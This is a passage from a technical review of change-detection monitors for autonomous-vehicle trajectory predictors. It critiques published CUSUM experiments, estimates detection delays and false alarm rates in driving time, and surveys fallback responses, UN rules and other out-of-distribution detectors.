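| DC-MMD | 17.52 | 20.50 | 20.67 |
| Mode-Aware CUSUM | 26.87 | 31.97 | 34.39 |
| CUSUM with Gaussian mixtures | 36.18 | 43.42 | 47.03 |
| Classical CUSUM | 41.35 | 57.06 | 62.85 |

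DC-MMD slows down by 17% and 18%, while the classical CUSUM slows by 38% and 52%. It is plausible that DC-MMD slows down less, because a kernel with a maximum value limits the influence of any one extreme error. However, Guo and Su give DC-MMD's slowdown as 6% and 9% in the text.

The delays also look odd. All twelve Laplace and Student-t delays in the published table, including those of two further methods, equal the bell-curve delay multiplied by a whole-number percentage, to within a hundredth of a step. For example, 41.35 × 1.38 is 57.06 and 41.35 × 1.52 is 62.85. Measured delays would almost never all fit this pattern. This suggests that the delays were calculated from rounded percentages rather than taken directly from the runs, so the experiment needs repeating before anyone relies on it.

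### False alarms without a unit

Guo and Su ran the heavy-tail comparison at an MTFA of "about 2" and the comparison with unknown $g$ at "about 1", without giving a unit. The unit can't be steps, because raising an alarm based on a coin toss at every step would give an MTFA of two steps and detect any change within about two steps on average, far fewer than 17. Their false-alarm theorem also implies an MTFA of at least one block, or 50 steps.

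If the unit is blocks, an MTFA of 1 means that DC-MMD raises an alarm at the end of the first block regardless of the traffic. If the numbers are exponents of ten, they stand for 10 and 100 steps, and 10 is still below the minimum. Thousands of steps would make sense, but nothing in the paper confirms that unit. If the thresholds were matched properly, the reported delays can be compared with one another, but without the unit a designer can't work out what false alarm rate comes with a delay of 17 steps.

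The delay is also too short for separate blocks of 50. Even a test that always raised an alarm at the end of the block containing the change would take 24.5 steps on average to detect a change that began at a random step. If the experiments used overlapping blocks instead, the theorems don't cover the tested procedure.

### How strong the baselines are

In the first paper, CUSUM Mix has a large information advantage. Guo and colleagues fit $g$ to errors from the altered traffic and don't mention keeping separate traffic for the test. The z-score doesn't use $g$, so beating it mainly shows that knowing about the change helps, which the theory already predicts. The chi-square rule does use $g$, but it doesn't use the direction of the evidence.

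The later papers include earlier versions of CUSUM, which are stronger baselines, but their other baselines are weak. The Gaussian-mixture detector was designed to examine a predictor's internal features, as Guo and Su explain, but in 2026 they gave every method only the stream of prediction errors. This made the inputs equal but left that detector without the features it was designed to use.

The AUROC of 0.478 for NLL is also surprisingly low. If the logarithms of normal errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and the alteration multiplies every error by 2.5, ranking samples by error size alone gives an AUROC of 0.74. No paper includes this simple ranking or a moving average of recent errors, an obvious method to try first. The 2026 comparison of computing time includes deep ensembles, which estimate uncertainty by running several copies of a predictor. They take more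 than 10 milliseconds per step, against less than 0.01 for DC-MMD, but the comparison of detection performance omits them.

### From altered tracks to unfamiliar roads

The first paper opens with a picture of a vehicle moving from straight lanes to a complex intersection, but none of the experiments reproduces that change. They use real recordings and an artificial form of novelty, which the researchers chose because it makes forecasts worse. The experiments can therefore show how quickly a test reacts once errors have risen, but not how often unfamiliar traffic raises them, or by how much.

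Detection delay depends heavily on how much the errors rise. In the 2026 paper, the rise is large and unusually uniform, at 142% to 153% in all six combinations. If an unfamiliar junction raised errors by only 30%, and the logarithms of the errors followed a bell curve, the shift would be 0.26 instead of 0.91 and the KL divergence would be 12 times smaller. Even a CUSUM test designed for exactly this change would need about 12 times as long to detect it. A delay of 17 steps would become about 200, and the vehicle might have left the junction by then.

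The altered errors stay high from the onset until the end of the run, which suits a cumulative test. A naturally novel situation may instead begin and end within one junction, or make errors more variable without raising their average.

The same datasets could support a more realistic experiment. A researcher could train a predictor on the nuScenes recordings from Boston and test it on those from Singapore, or remove every roundabout from the training data and then test the predictor on roundabouts. The monitor would then process the errors the new traffic produced, in their original order. Guo and Su cite SafeShift, a 2024 work on safety-informed distribution shifts for trajectory prediction, but don't use it in their tests.

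The other gap is that the experiments did not test newer predictors. In the revised 2025 paper, Guo and Su explain that they chose GRIP++ and FQA for diversity rather than recency. A monitor that needs only errors will run on any predictor, but its performance depends on how those errors are distributed. A predictor that uses maps and outputs several paths could have smaller normal errors, which would make a failure easier to detect. It could also resist a single misplaced position, and the same alteration would then produce little error to detect. The published delays can't be assumed to apply to such a predictor without new measurements.

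All the results come from one group, and the later papers cite no replication by anyone else. An independent team could start with the easiest check, rerunning CUSUM, the shift test and DC-MMD on one public dataset, using continuous tracks and reporting MTFA in steps. That would resolve most of the contradictions in the published numbers.

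## Judging the delay and the false alarms in seconds and hours of driving

A threshold of 7, which Guo and colleagues use in their ApolloScape example, guarantees about 1,100 steps between false alarms on average. At two steps per second, that is nine minutes of driving. If the vehicle runs a separate test for each of 20 road users, the interval falls to 27 seconds. In their 2025 experiments with switching error modes, Guo and Su list mean times to false alarm equivalent to 10 to 25 minutes. Few drivers would accept a request to take the wheel that often, so a real vehicle needs a higher threshold, which lengthens the detection delay.

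### One false alarm in 100 hours

Suppose the vehicle scores $N$ road users $r$ times per second, runs a separate test for each, and may raise one false alarm in $H$ hours. If the errors are independent, the threshold and the average time from onset to alarm are

$$b=\ln(3600\,H\,r\,N),\qquad T\approx\frac{L}{r}+\frac{b}{r\,\text{KL}(g,f)} .$$

The first part of $T$ is the observation lag, and the second is the detection delay. For one false alarm in 100 hours, the table uses the KL divergences Guo and colleagues report for ApolloScape, 1.98 for GRIP++ and 0.2026 for FQA.

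| Steps per second | MTFA (steps) | $b$, one road user | $b$, 20 road users | Detection delay at KL 1.98 | Detection delay at KL 0.20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 720,000 | 13.5 | 16.5 | 8 steps (4.2 s) | 81 steps (41 s) |
| 10 | 3,600,000 | 15.1 | 18.1 | 9 steps (0.9 s) | 89 steps (8.9 s) |

The delays are for 20 road users. At two steps per second, with the three-second lag, the alarm comes about 7 seconds after the onset in the good case and 44 seconds after in the bad case. If the other published value for FQA, 1.01, is correct, the alarm comes after about 11 seconds.

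Tightening the limit to one false alarm in 1,000 hours of driving adds only 0.6 seconds to the detection delay in the good case and 6 seconds in the bad one.

Most of the apparent gain from sampling ten times per second is illusory, because successive three-second forecasts would share 29 of their 30 positions. If every five successive errors were identical, the monitor would get no more information per second than at two steps per second, and the detection delay would return to 4.2 seconds. In the extreme case at two steps per second, where every six successive errors are identical, the delay is 22 seconds at a divergence of 1.98 and more than three and a half minutes at 0.20, for the same false alarm limit. Real delays should lie between these figures and those in the table.

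The published delays give another estimate. Under Markov switching, Mode-Aware CUSUM had a delay of 11.2 steps at an MTFA of about 2,200 steps. If the delay grows in proportion to the logarithm of the MTFA, the 100-hour design with 20 road users would have a delay of about 24 steps, or 12 seconds. The ordinary CUSUM test in the same comparison would take about 22 seconds. Both figures exclude the observation lag.

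Scoring only two of the six ApolloScape positions would cut the lag by two seconds but weaken the signal. In the good case, the total delay still falls as long as the KL divergence stays above about 1.34. In the bad case, the detection delay is so long that a drop of just 5% in the divergence cancels the two-second reduction.

A long delay is also a problem when each road user has a separate test, because most neighbours leave before a 41-second test can finish. For changes that affect everyone, such as snow, the designer can add up the scores of all 20 road users at each step and run one test on the total. If their errors were independent, the drift would be 20 times as large, and the test would need only three or four steps even at a divergence of 0.20. If the errors are so correlated that 20 road users provide only as much information as five independent ones, it would need about 13 steps.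 The 20 separate tests are still necessary to detect changes that affect one car, such as debris, and running the pooled test alongside them raises the threshold by only 0.05.

To claim the 100-hour figure with 95% confidence, the designer needs about 300 hours of normal driving without a false alarm, far more than the public datasets contain. A manufacturer could collect this much data by running the monitor on test vehicles and recording its alarms without acting on them.

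### How much time the vehicle has

Guo and colleagues intend to respond by handing control to a human driver. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026) reviews 100 articles on such handovers and defines takeover time as the interval from the request to the driver's first conscious steering or braking input. One analysis of 520 cases in the literature found an average of 2.72 seconds, with study averages ranging from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. In data on 1,143 takeovers from four manufacturers, the figure was 1.14 seconds. The distribution has a long right tail, so a design based on the average leaves many drivers too little time.

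Poor visibility may not slow a driver's first reaction. In a simulator experiment with 30 drivers, *Examining the Effects of Visibility and Time Headway on the Takeover Risk* found a mean reaction time of 3.12 seconds and no significant effect of visibility distance. But drivers may not yet have safe control when they make their first input. Recommended time budgets range from 5 to 15 seconds, and Liang and colleagues calculate that these budgets leave an average of 6 seconds after the first input. *Post-Takeover Proficiency in Conditionally Automated Driving* cites one experiment in which drivers reacted most safely with 7 seconds' warning, and another in which they understood the situation best with 16 to 30 seconds.

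These budgets measure the time before the vehicle reaches the limit of what it can handle, but an alarm from prediction errors comes after that limit. In the good case, the forecasts have been unreliable for 7 seconds when the request appears. The average driver makes a first input about 10 seconds after the forecasts become unreliable and, allowing the further 6 seconds, has settled control at about 16. A car travelling at 15 metres per second covers 240 metres in those 16 seconds. The vehicle therefore has to drive safely on its own while the driver takes over.

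Late takeover requests also occur in cars on the road today. In tests of two real vehicles, *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios* found that the request came only about half a second before the car left its lane.

Automatic braking is faster than a handover. A May 2026 proposal to amend draft UN rules includes a deceleration of 4 metres per second squared (GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026)). At that rate, a car takes 3.8 seconds and 28 metres to stop from 15 metres per second, and 7.5 seconds and 113 metres from 30 metres per second. In the good case, the slower car would stop about 11 seconds after the onset.

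A cut-in ends sooner than that. A car that moves 3.5 metres sideways to change lanes, accelerating at 1 metre per second squared for the first half and slowing at the same rate for the second, takes 3.7 seconds. At 2 metres per second squared, it takes 2.6 seconds. The other durations in this table are rough illustrations.

| Situation | Duration | Alarm after 7 s | Alarm after 44 s |
|---|---|---|---|
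| Sudden cut-in | 3–4 s | too late | too late |
| Swerve around debris | about 5 s | too late | too late |
| One unfamiliar junction | about 20 s | 13 s left | too late |
| 1 km of roadworks at 12 m/s | 83 s | 76 s left | 39 s left |
| Snow | hours | in time | in time |
| A new city | days | in time | in time |

The monitor can therefore protect a vehicle from changes that last, but not from the first dangerous moment of any change. It misses the debris case that introduced this line of work. For a single cut-in, the vehicle must rely on collision avoidance that reacts to the current distance and closing speed.

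An unfamiliar type of junction is a borderline case, because each visit is short but the visits recur. Suppose a car spends ten seconds at each roundabout, at a KL divergence of 0.20. One visit adds about 4 to the statistic, and the normal driving that follows brings it back to zero. The vehicle can already identify roundabouts from its map, so the designer can keep a separate statistic that is updated only there. The evidence then accumulates across visits, and a threshold of 16.5 gives an alarm at about the fifth visit.

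### What to do after an alarm

Guo and Su leave fallback manoeuvres to future work in both follow-up papers, so a designer has to look elsewhere for how the vehicle should respond to an alarm. The choice of response determines how many false alarms are acceptable.

A car that slows from 15 to 12 metres per second for a minute loses about 12 seconds, so one false alarm an hour would add only 0.3% to its travel time. At the lower speed, the car can stop in 18 metres instead of 28, braking at 4 metres per second squared. It should slow gently, because hard braking after a false alarm creates the same risk of a rear-end collision as the false lane change in the debris case.

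Wider safety margins have little effect on an open road but can leave a vehicle unable to move in traffic. In the 2026 experiments, GRIP++'s average error on ApolloScape rose to 3.74 metres. A sideways margin of that size around every forecast would cover the whole next lane. It is more practical to add most of the margin lengthwise, by keeping a longer gap to the car ahead.

The planner could also switch to a simpler predictor, such as one that assumes every road user keeps its current velocity. This predictor doesn't depend on training data, but it fails when someone turns or brakes. The vehicle can run both predictors continuously and switch only if the simpler one has had smaller errors since the estimated onset.

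Recent runtime-safety systems use similar responses. In *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026), the vehicle switches to conservative lane-following at reduced speed when the system predicts that a planned command would lead to an unsafe state or make the rest of the trip impossible. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) describes a controller by Musau and colleagues that calculates which states the vehicle could soon reach and hands control to a separate safety controller if any look dangerous.

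Other researchers generate the fallback when it is needed. FORTRESS, the method in *Real-Time Out-of-Distribution Failure Prevention via Multi-Modal Reasoning* (2025), uses large pretrained models to find a safe goal and plans a route to it. According to that paper, the earlier method AESOP heads for a predefined goal without checking whether the route is safe. Anyone combining one of these methods with an error monitor has to check its assumptions about other road users. A dangerous plan can pass the safety check if the check uses the same forecasts that triggered the alarm.

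Remote help takes more operator time as the fleet grows. With one false alarm per 100 hours of driving, 1,000 vehicles driving ten hours a day produce 100 false calls a day. At five minutes each, these calls take about eight hours of operator time, which is manageable. Real changes are harder to staff for, because snow would make hundreds of vehicles call at once.

Drivers stop trusting handover requests that seem unnecessary. If real failures come once in 1,000 hours and false alarms once in 100, ten out of eleven alarms are false. Liang and colleagues cite a warning that drivers may mistake even a genuine request for a false alarm if it comes early, and may then not respond. A request prompted by a prediction failure is especially easy to dismiss because the road can look normal.

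A controlled stop is the last resort. On a quiet street it mostly causes delay, but in a motorway lane the stopped car endangers the traffic behind it. The alarm alone is weak grounds for stopping there, because it indicates that recent forecasts have been poor, not that a collision is near.

### Several thresholds instead of one

Because some responses have much greater drawbacks than others, they shouldn't all share a threshold. Guo and colleagues propose a tiered alarm system as future work, with several thresholds to prioritize critical warnings and filter out harmless anomalies, but they don't specify the tiers. Here is one possible set for 20 road users at two steps per second, again assuming independent errors and excluding the observation lag.

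| Response | One false alarm per | Threshold | Delay at KL 1.98 | Delay at KL 0.20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Longer gaps, slightly lower speed | hour | 11.9 | 3.0 s | 29 s |
| Much lower speed, call for remote help or a driver | 100 hours | 16.5 | 4.2 s | 41 s |
| Controlled stop | 10,000 hours | 21.1 | 5.3 s | 52 s |

Accepting a hundred times as many false alarms brings the alarm forward by only about a second in the good case and 11 seconds in the bad one, so tiers are a poor way to get an early warning. They are useful because most false alarms lead only to a mild response. In normal traffic, a statistic that has just reached the first threshold has about a 1% chance of reaching the second before it returns to zero.

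The monitor must not reset the statistic at the first tier, or it could never build up to the second. The mild response should continue until the statistic has fallen well below the first threshold. Otherwise a statistic hovering around 11.9 would make the car slow down and speed up repeatedly.

The thresholds can also depend on the situation. The first tier adds little when the car is already driving slowly with a large gap, but a lower first-tier threshold might be justified when the car is approaching a school crossing.

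### Restarting and returning to normal

After an alarm, Mode-Aware CUSUM resets its statistics to zero and resumes at the next step, so it can detect several changes in one drive. The distance-based test in the 2026 paper by Guo and Su stops at its first alarm, so a designer has to add a restart rule.

Traffic may still be abnormal after a reset. If the change persists, the 100-hour design raises a new alarm about every 4 seconds at a KL divergence of 1.98, and every 41 seconds at 0.20. Ten seconds without an alarm are therefore good evidence of a return to normal at a divergence of 1.98, but almost no evidence at 0.20.

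For three seconds after an alarm on ApolloScape, the restarted monitor still receives errors from forecasts made before the alarm. A swapped track, which spoils 11 forecasts in a row, could set off a second alarm. Ignoring the errors from those earlier forecasts reduces this risk but doesn't remove it, because the swap also stays in the predictor's input for a while.

A more direct way to recognise the return to normal is to run CUSUM in reverse, with the score $\ln(f/g)$. The statistic starts at zero when the alarm goes off, drifts down while the errors follow $g$, and rises once they follow $f$. If the designer allows one wrong all-clear per hour of OOD driving for a single error stream, the threshold is $\ln 7{,}200\approx8.9$. For GRIP++ on ApolloScape, Guo and colleagues report a drift of −1.69 per step in normal traffic. The reverse test would therefore rise by 1.69 per step and take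 about five steps to reach the threshold. With the observation lag, the all-clear comes between 5 and 6 seconds after the return.

The reverse test needs $g$, and the vehicle now has some errors drawn from it. But one minute contains only 20 non-overlapping three-second horizons per road user, so an estimate of $g$ from a single road user would be rough. The minimum-shift distribution can be used instead. With this substitute, the limit on wrong all-clears still holds if $f$ is a normal distribution and the true shift is at least $\kappa$.

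The fallback can make the errors look normal. A car that slows down or stops changes how its neighbours behave, and slow traffic is easier to forecast. If the vehicle then speeds up, the errors may return and set off another alarm. To avoid this cycle, the designer can fit a separate $f$ to cautious driving and let the vehicle regain speed in stages, with a new all-clear at each stage. The original predictor also has to keep running during the fallback, because its errors are needed to judge whether it has recovered.

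*AutoAgent0* (2026), a system that checks driving plans before carrying them out, instead resumes normal control after a recovery manoeuvre only if a plan from the normal planner passes its safety check. If none does, it plans another recovery. If no plan passes at all, it brakes conservatively, without the assurance of a checked plan. Requiring both an acceptable plan and an all-clear from the error monitor would be safer than either alone, because a plan can pass while the predictor is still unreliable.

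### What the new UN rules require

On 24 June 2026 the UN body that harmonises vehicle rules adopted the first international regulation for fully driverless systems, as reported in Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). It is UN Regulation No. 185, according to GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle regulations. According to a notice in the UN Treaty Collection (2026), it will enter into force on the date it specifies, except in countries that object or choose not to apply it.

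Manufacturers must present a safety case, which is a structured argument that the system poses no unreasonable risk, and must monitor and report the system's performance in service. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the Japanese co-chair of the drafting group said the rules rely more on these duties than on strict pass-or-fail tests. A manufacturer that uses an error monitor would therefore have to justify the monitor's delay and false alarm rate in the safety case. The calculations above show that the most important evidence would be the MTFA measured on continuous drives and the delay measured on naturally unfamiliar traffic.

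In-service monitoring under these rules is meant to assess real-world performance after deployment (UN News, 2026), whereas an alarm warns of a problem during a drive. The same prediction errors could serve both purposes. If forecasts get worse across a fleet in one district, the manufacturer can retrain the predictor even if no single vehicle's errors are enough to trigger an alarm.

That would require vehicles to keep longer records than they need for a collision. The May 2026 amendment proposal, which concerns a parallel global regulation, specifies images from 7 seconds before an event to 7 seconds after it. If an alarm triggered such a recording, the images would start at about the onset in the good case and 37 seconds after the onset in the bad case. A vehicle can easily store the prediction errors of a whole drive, because an hour of errors for 20 road users, at two steps per second,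 comes to 144,000 numbers, or well under a megabyte.

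## Other ways to notice that a predictor is failing

An error monitor can score a full forecast only after the forecast period has passed, which is three seconds on ApolloScape and six on nuScenes. Other signals are available as soon as the predictor runs, but they are usually weaker. They indicate unfamiliar traffic or high predictor uncertainty, and a forecast can be wrong without either.

### Disagreement between predictors

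A deep ensemble is a set of predictors trained separately for the same task. They tend to agree in traffic like their training data and may diverge elsewhere, so a wide spread in their forecasts is a warning. Monte Carlo dropout gets a similar spread from one network by running it several times with randomly chosen units switched off, but the network must have been trained to work with missing units.

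Guo and Su timed both methods in the revised version of their paper on Mode-Aware CUSUM. The ensemble took 38.7 milliseconds per step and dropout took 29.4, compared with 4.3 for ordinary CUSUM and 5.1 for Mode-Aware CUSUM. They don't state the hardware, the number of copies in the ensemble or the number of dropout runs. CUSUM's arithmetic takes almost no time, so nearly all of the 4.3 milliseconds must be one run of the predictor. The ensemble's time then corresponds to about nine runs and dropout's to about seven. At two forecasts per second, the vehicle has 500 milliseconds per step, which is enough for either method, but at ten per second the ensemble would use more than a third of the available time.

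Accuracy is the bigger problem. *Joint Out-of-Distribution Detection and Uncertainty Estimation for Trajectory Prediction* (Wiederer, Schmidt et al., 2023) compares detectors on Shifts, a dataset built to test predictors in unfamiliar conditions. The training recordings come from Moscow in dry weather, and 27% of the test recordings come from other cities or from rain and snow. Two ensembles of five predictors recognised the unfamiliar recordings with an AUROC of 52.1% and 50.9%, hardly better than the 50% expected from guessing. The single predictors did slightly better, at 52.8% and 51.8%.

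An ensemble doesn't reveal a mistake that all its members make. In the debris case, five networks trained on the same recordings may all forecast the false lane change, and their agreement would wrongly suggest that the forecast is reliable.

### How much real novelty raises the errors

Shifts also provides a measurement of prediction errors in naturally unfamiliar traffic, which the Northeastern group's experiments lack. For the predictor that Wiederer and colleagues built, the average displacement error, weighted by the probability of each candidate path, rises 20%, from 1.03 metres in familiar conditions to 1.23 in unfamiliar ones. For the four other models with separate figures, the rise is between 21% and 27%. In Guo and Su's tests of Mode-Aware CUSUM, their alterations raised the average displacement error on NGSIM by only 27% for one predictor and 30% for the other, but in their tests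 of DC-MMD, the error rose by 142% to 153% on every dataset.

Error monitoring would be slow to detect a rise as small as the one on Shifts. If the logarithms of the errors again follow a bell curve, a monitor that takes 17 steps to detect a 150% rise would take about 440 steps to detect a 20% rise. A small number of forecasts may be much worse than the average, and a monitor would detect these sooner if they came from the same stretch of road.

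If the errors have a standard deviation of 1 on the log scale, ranking the Shifts recordings by their true errors would give an AUROC of only about 55%. Most forecasts in a new city are about as good as those in Moscow, so a low AUROC on Shifts doesn't prove that a method misses bad forecasts.

### Reading the predictor's internal features

Most modern predictors have an encoder, which turns the scene into a list of numbers called features, and a decoder, which turns the features into forecasts. Wiederer and colleagues fit a Gaussian mixture with six components to the 128 features the encoder produces for each road user in the training data. A road user whose features have low probability under the mixture counts as unfamiliar. This check takes 0.05 milliseconds and works without retraining the predictor, but it needs access to the encoder.

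They also train a small network to estimate the prediction error from the same features. To test a score, they discard forecasts a few at a time, starting with the worst scores, and average the errors of the rest after each step. The area under the resulting curve is small if the forecasts with the worst scores are also the ones with the largest errors.

| Score | AUROC for unfamiliar recordings | Area under the error curve |
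|---|---|---|
| Feature density | 56.8% | 0.440 |
| Estimated error | 52.3% | 0.232 |
| Random order | 50% | 0.536 |
| True error | – | 0.190 |

Feature density detects new cities and weather slightly better, but the estimated error is far better at finding bad forecasts. Ranking forecasts by estimated error gets 88% of the way from a random order to a perfect ranking, compared with 28% for density. The monitor is meant to detect a loss of accuracy, so the estimated error is the more useful signal, and a CUSUM test can process it immediately.

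Its weakness is that the network has learned only which familiar scenes are difficult. If an unfamiliar scene produces ordinary features, the estimated error stays low while the true error rises. The designer can monitor this gap by subtracting the logarithm of the estimated error from that of the observed error, once the observed error is available. An error of 1.6 metres then gives a difference of zero in the city, where the network estimates 1.6 metres, but 0.69 on a motorway, where it estimates 0.8. The method would need testing on continuous drives, but it directly addresses the problem that led to Mode-Aware CUSUM.

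### Forecasting the past

De Vita, Wiederer and Belagiannis (2026), in *Forecasting the Past*, avoid the wait by testing the predictor on movements that the vehicle has already seen:

1. Split the observed history, five seconds on Shifts, into two halves.
2. Stretch the first half to the usual length and pass it through the predictor's unchanged encoder.
3. Use a new decoder, trained for this task, to forecast the second half.
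4. Compute the loss, which is high when the decoder gave the true path a low probability.
5. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the inputs of the decoder's last layer. The length of this gradient is the score.

The gradient measures how strongly those inputs would have to change to improve the forecast. On Shifts, the score reaches an AUROC of 71.0%, while the loss reaches only about 51%. The two can rank misses differently. For example, if the decoder predicts a position with standard deviation $\sigma$ and misses by $e$, the gradient with respect to the predicted position is $e/\sigma^2$. A miss of 1 metre with $\sigma = 1$ gives a gradient of 1, while a miss of 10 centimetres with $\sigma = 0.1$ gives a gradient of 10, despite its lower loss. The score therefore gives extra weight to misses by a confident decoder. The drawback is that typical gradients are also larger in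 easy traffic, where the decoder is rightly confident.

The method is less reliable on Argoverse, another driving dataset. De Vita and colleagues removed left turns, right turns or fast trajectories from the training data and tried to recognise them in testing. They report AUROCs of 70.3%, 71.3% and 79.2%, but the results varied between training runs, and the unfamiliar manoeuvres often had lower scores than the familiar ones. When that happens, the AUROC exceeds 50% only if low scores are treated as suspicious. A designer can't set an alarm without knowing in advance whether high or low scores indicate danger. De Vita and colleagues suspect that training failed to converge because they had removed so much of the data.

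They also tested the score in a driving simulator, one second before collisions, on 1,000 safe episodes and 1,000 that ended in a crash. It reached 96.1% at intersections, compared with 67.9% for the best alternative, and 95.8% at roundabouts. The score can therefore recognise an imminent crash, but this is a different task from noticing unfamiliar traffic, and one second leaves little time to brake. Computing the score takes 3 to 4 milliseconds.

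### Accumulating a signal that arrives at once

An AUROC of 71% is too low for an alarm based on a single forecast, but CUSUM can accumulate any score over successive forecasts. Conformal prediction is a convenient way to convert the score into a p-value first. The designer sets aside calibration examples from normal traffic, and the p-value of a new example is the share of them that look at least as strange. In normal traffic, the p-value is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. In unfamiliar traffic, it tends to be small.

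A p-value $p$ can be turned into evidence with the formula $0.5/\sqrt p$, which averages exactly 1 in normal traffic, just as the likelihood ratio $g/f$ does. CUSUM can therefore add up

$$\ell = \ln\frac{0.5}{\sqrt{p}} .$$

A p-value of 0.01 scores +1.6, one of 0.25 scores 0 and one of 1 scores −0.7. If the p-values are independent and the calibration set is large, the mean time to a false alarm is again about $e^b$ steps or more, and this result doesn't require assuming a form for $f$ or $g$. Without a floor, the product of the factors $0.5/\sqrt p$ is a martingale, meaning that its expected next value in normal traffic equals its current value.

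*Real-time Out-of-distribution Detection in Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems* (Cai and Koutsoukos, 2020) applies this idea to camera images in a simulated emergency-braking system. One network estimates the distance to a stopped car, and simulated rain can make its estimates wrong. A second network, an autoencoder trained on the same images, reproduces each new image, but poorly if the image is unlike those it was trained on. The autoencoder generates between 5 and 20 reproductions of each frame. The detector combines their p-values into a martingale, using an average over many formulas like the one above, and CUSUM adds up the martingale's logarithm minus a constant.

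With ten reproductions per frame, the monitor raised no false alarms in 108 normal episodes and detected the rain in all 92 others after about 19 frames, or just under a second. That is much faster than any error monitor with a three-second lag. The evidence on false alarms is weak, however. Cai and Koutsoukos chose the settings by searching for a short delay and don't mention using separate episodes for the search. If normal episodes last seven seconds, like the one they describe, all 108 last about 13 minutes in total. No false alarms in that time supports only an MTFA above about four minutes.

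The p-values from the reproductions are also far from independent. With five reproductions and a threshold of 42, the monitor raised false alarms in two of the 108 episodes, while independent p-values would make a false alarm at that threshold practically impossible. All the reproductions come from one image, so a single odd object affects every p-value. In one normal episode, a speed-limit sign made them small. The monitor can also be too slow to keep up with the incoming frames, because twenty reproductions take 75 milliseconds and a new frame arrives every 50.

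A monitor on sensor input detects novelty whether or not it matters. In a second experiment, painted lines on the road were meant to make a self-driving car crash. The monitor flagged all 105 attacked runs, but only 69 ended in a crash. *Real-time out-of-distribution detection in cyber-physical systems with learning-enabled components* (Cai and Koutsoukos, 2022) reduces this problem by giving more weight to the parts of the image that influence the monitored network's output, which requires access to that network. The paper also extends the tests to real recordings from Ford vehicles.

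The accumulation step can use a score from any source, though neither paper monitors a trajectory predictor. Suppose the gradient score follows bell curves of equal width in familiar and unfamiliar traffic. An AUROC of 71% means their centres are 0.78 standard deviations apart, with a KL divergence of 0.31 per step. A CUSUM test with a threshold of 7 would need about 23 independent scores to detect the change. Feature density, with an AUROC of 56.8%, would need about 240. Successive scores on the road share most of their history, so they aren't independent and the real delays would be longer.

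### Errors that matter to the planned path

Farid, Veer and colleagues (2022), in *Task-Relevant Failure Detection for Trajectory Predictors in Autonomous Vehicles*, count a forecast as a failure only if the situation turns out worse for the planner than expected. If a neighbouring car turns away from the autonomous vehicle when the predictor expected it to go straight, the forecast is wrong but the road ahead is clear. An ordinary error monitor counts this error in full, while their method doesn't treat it as a failure.

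This method needs a predictor that can generate many possible futures and a cost function from the planner that assigns higher costs to more dangerous or less comfortable situations. It computes the cost of each sampled future and compares these costs with the one observed as the future unfolds. It raises an alarm when the observed cost ranks near or above the top of the predicted ones. Because the monitor makes this comparison at every step, it can react before the end of the horizon, but only after the other car has done something that raises the observed cost.

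The researchers tested the method on 2,568 forecasts from nuPlan, a driving dataset, and labelled the harmful failures by hand. The method reached an AUROC of 0.946, compared with 0.693 for a test of how probable the observed movements were under the forecast. At its best setting, the method missed 7.9% of harmful failures and flagged 8.4% of the other forecasts. Only 3.5% of the forecasts were harmful failures, so about seven in ten alarms would be false. In separate recordings of human driving without collisions, the probability test flagged 58.5% of forecasts and the method flagged between 5.4% and 6.4%, so most surprising movements appear to be harmless.

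Farid and colleagues prove limits on the error rates, but these cover only the uncertainty from using a finite number of samples. If the monitor draws 59 futures and raises an alarm when the observed cost exceeds all of them, the chance of an alarm when that cost is outside the top 5% of the predicted distribution is at most 4.9%. The two limits always add up to 100%, so the limit on missed failures is 95.1%. Even with a perfect predictor, the observed cost would exceed all 59 samples once in 60 steps on average, or every 30 seconds at two steps per second.

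They suggest requiring several alarms before responding. CUSUM is a better way to do this, because the rank of the observed cost among the samples is a p-value and can be used directly in the formula above.

The cost monitor would probably miss the debris case. The falsely predicted lane change leads the planner to predict a dangerous situation, so the observed cost is lower than predicted and the monitor raises no alarm while the vehicle brakes unnecessarily. The cost monitor should therefore supplement an error monitor instead of replacing it.

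### Testing the average loss

*Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (Podkopaev and Ramdas, 2021) describes a test for whether a model's average loss has risen by more than a tolerated amount. The test uses held-out data to compute an upper limit for the average loss in normal conditions. During use, it updates a lower limit for the running average loss after every observation and raises an alarm when the lower limit exceeds the upper one by more than the tolerance. The limits remain valid however often the monitor checks them, so if the designer chooses $\delta = 0.05$, for example, the chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most 5%, however long the drive.

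The test needs only the predictor's outputs and the true outcomes, which may arrive late. It doesn't need $f$ or $g$, but the loss must have a maximum. For trajectories, the designer could cap errors at 10 metres and divide by 10. Podkopaev and Ramdas tried the test on image classifiers. Of the distortions they applied to handwritten digits, only shifting the digit's position consistently raised the error rate by more than the tolerated 10 percentage points. The test correctly raised no alarm for the visible but harmless distortions.

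The running average works poorly on a long drive because it never drops old errors. Suppose the ApolloScape errors rise from 1.48 to 3.74 metres after 10,000 normal steps, and the tolerance is half a metre. The running average needs about 2,840 more steps, or 24 minutes, to rise by half a metre, even without an allowance for uncertainty. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) also defines the monitored risk as an average over all steps so far, so old steps would dilute it in the same way.

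Podkopaev and Ramdas describe a remedy, based on Lorden's work, that starts a new test at every step and raises an alarm when any of these tests does. The guarantee changes from a small chance of ever raising a false alarm to an MTFA of at least $1/\delta$ steps. *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023) also treats harmful shifts as a change-point problem, and its method detects larger rises in average loss with less delay.

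*E-detectors* (2022) develops a general version of this approach, with guarantees that hold at any threshold and explicit limits on the worst average delay. For a loss $x$ between 0 and 1, a simple detector of this type replaces the log-likelihood ratio in CUSUM with

$$\ell = \ln\big(1+\lambda(x-m)\big),$$

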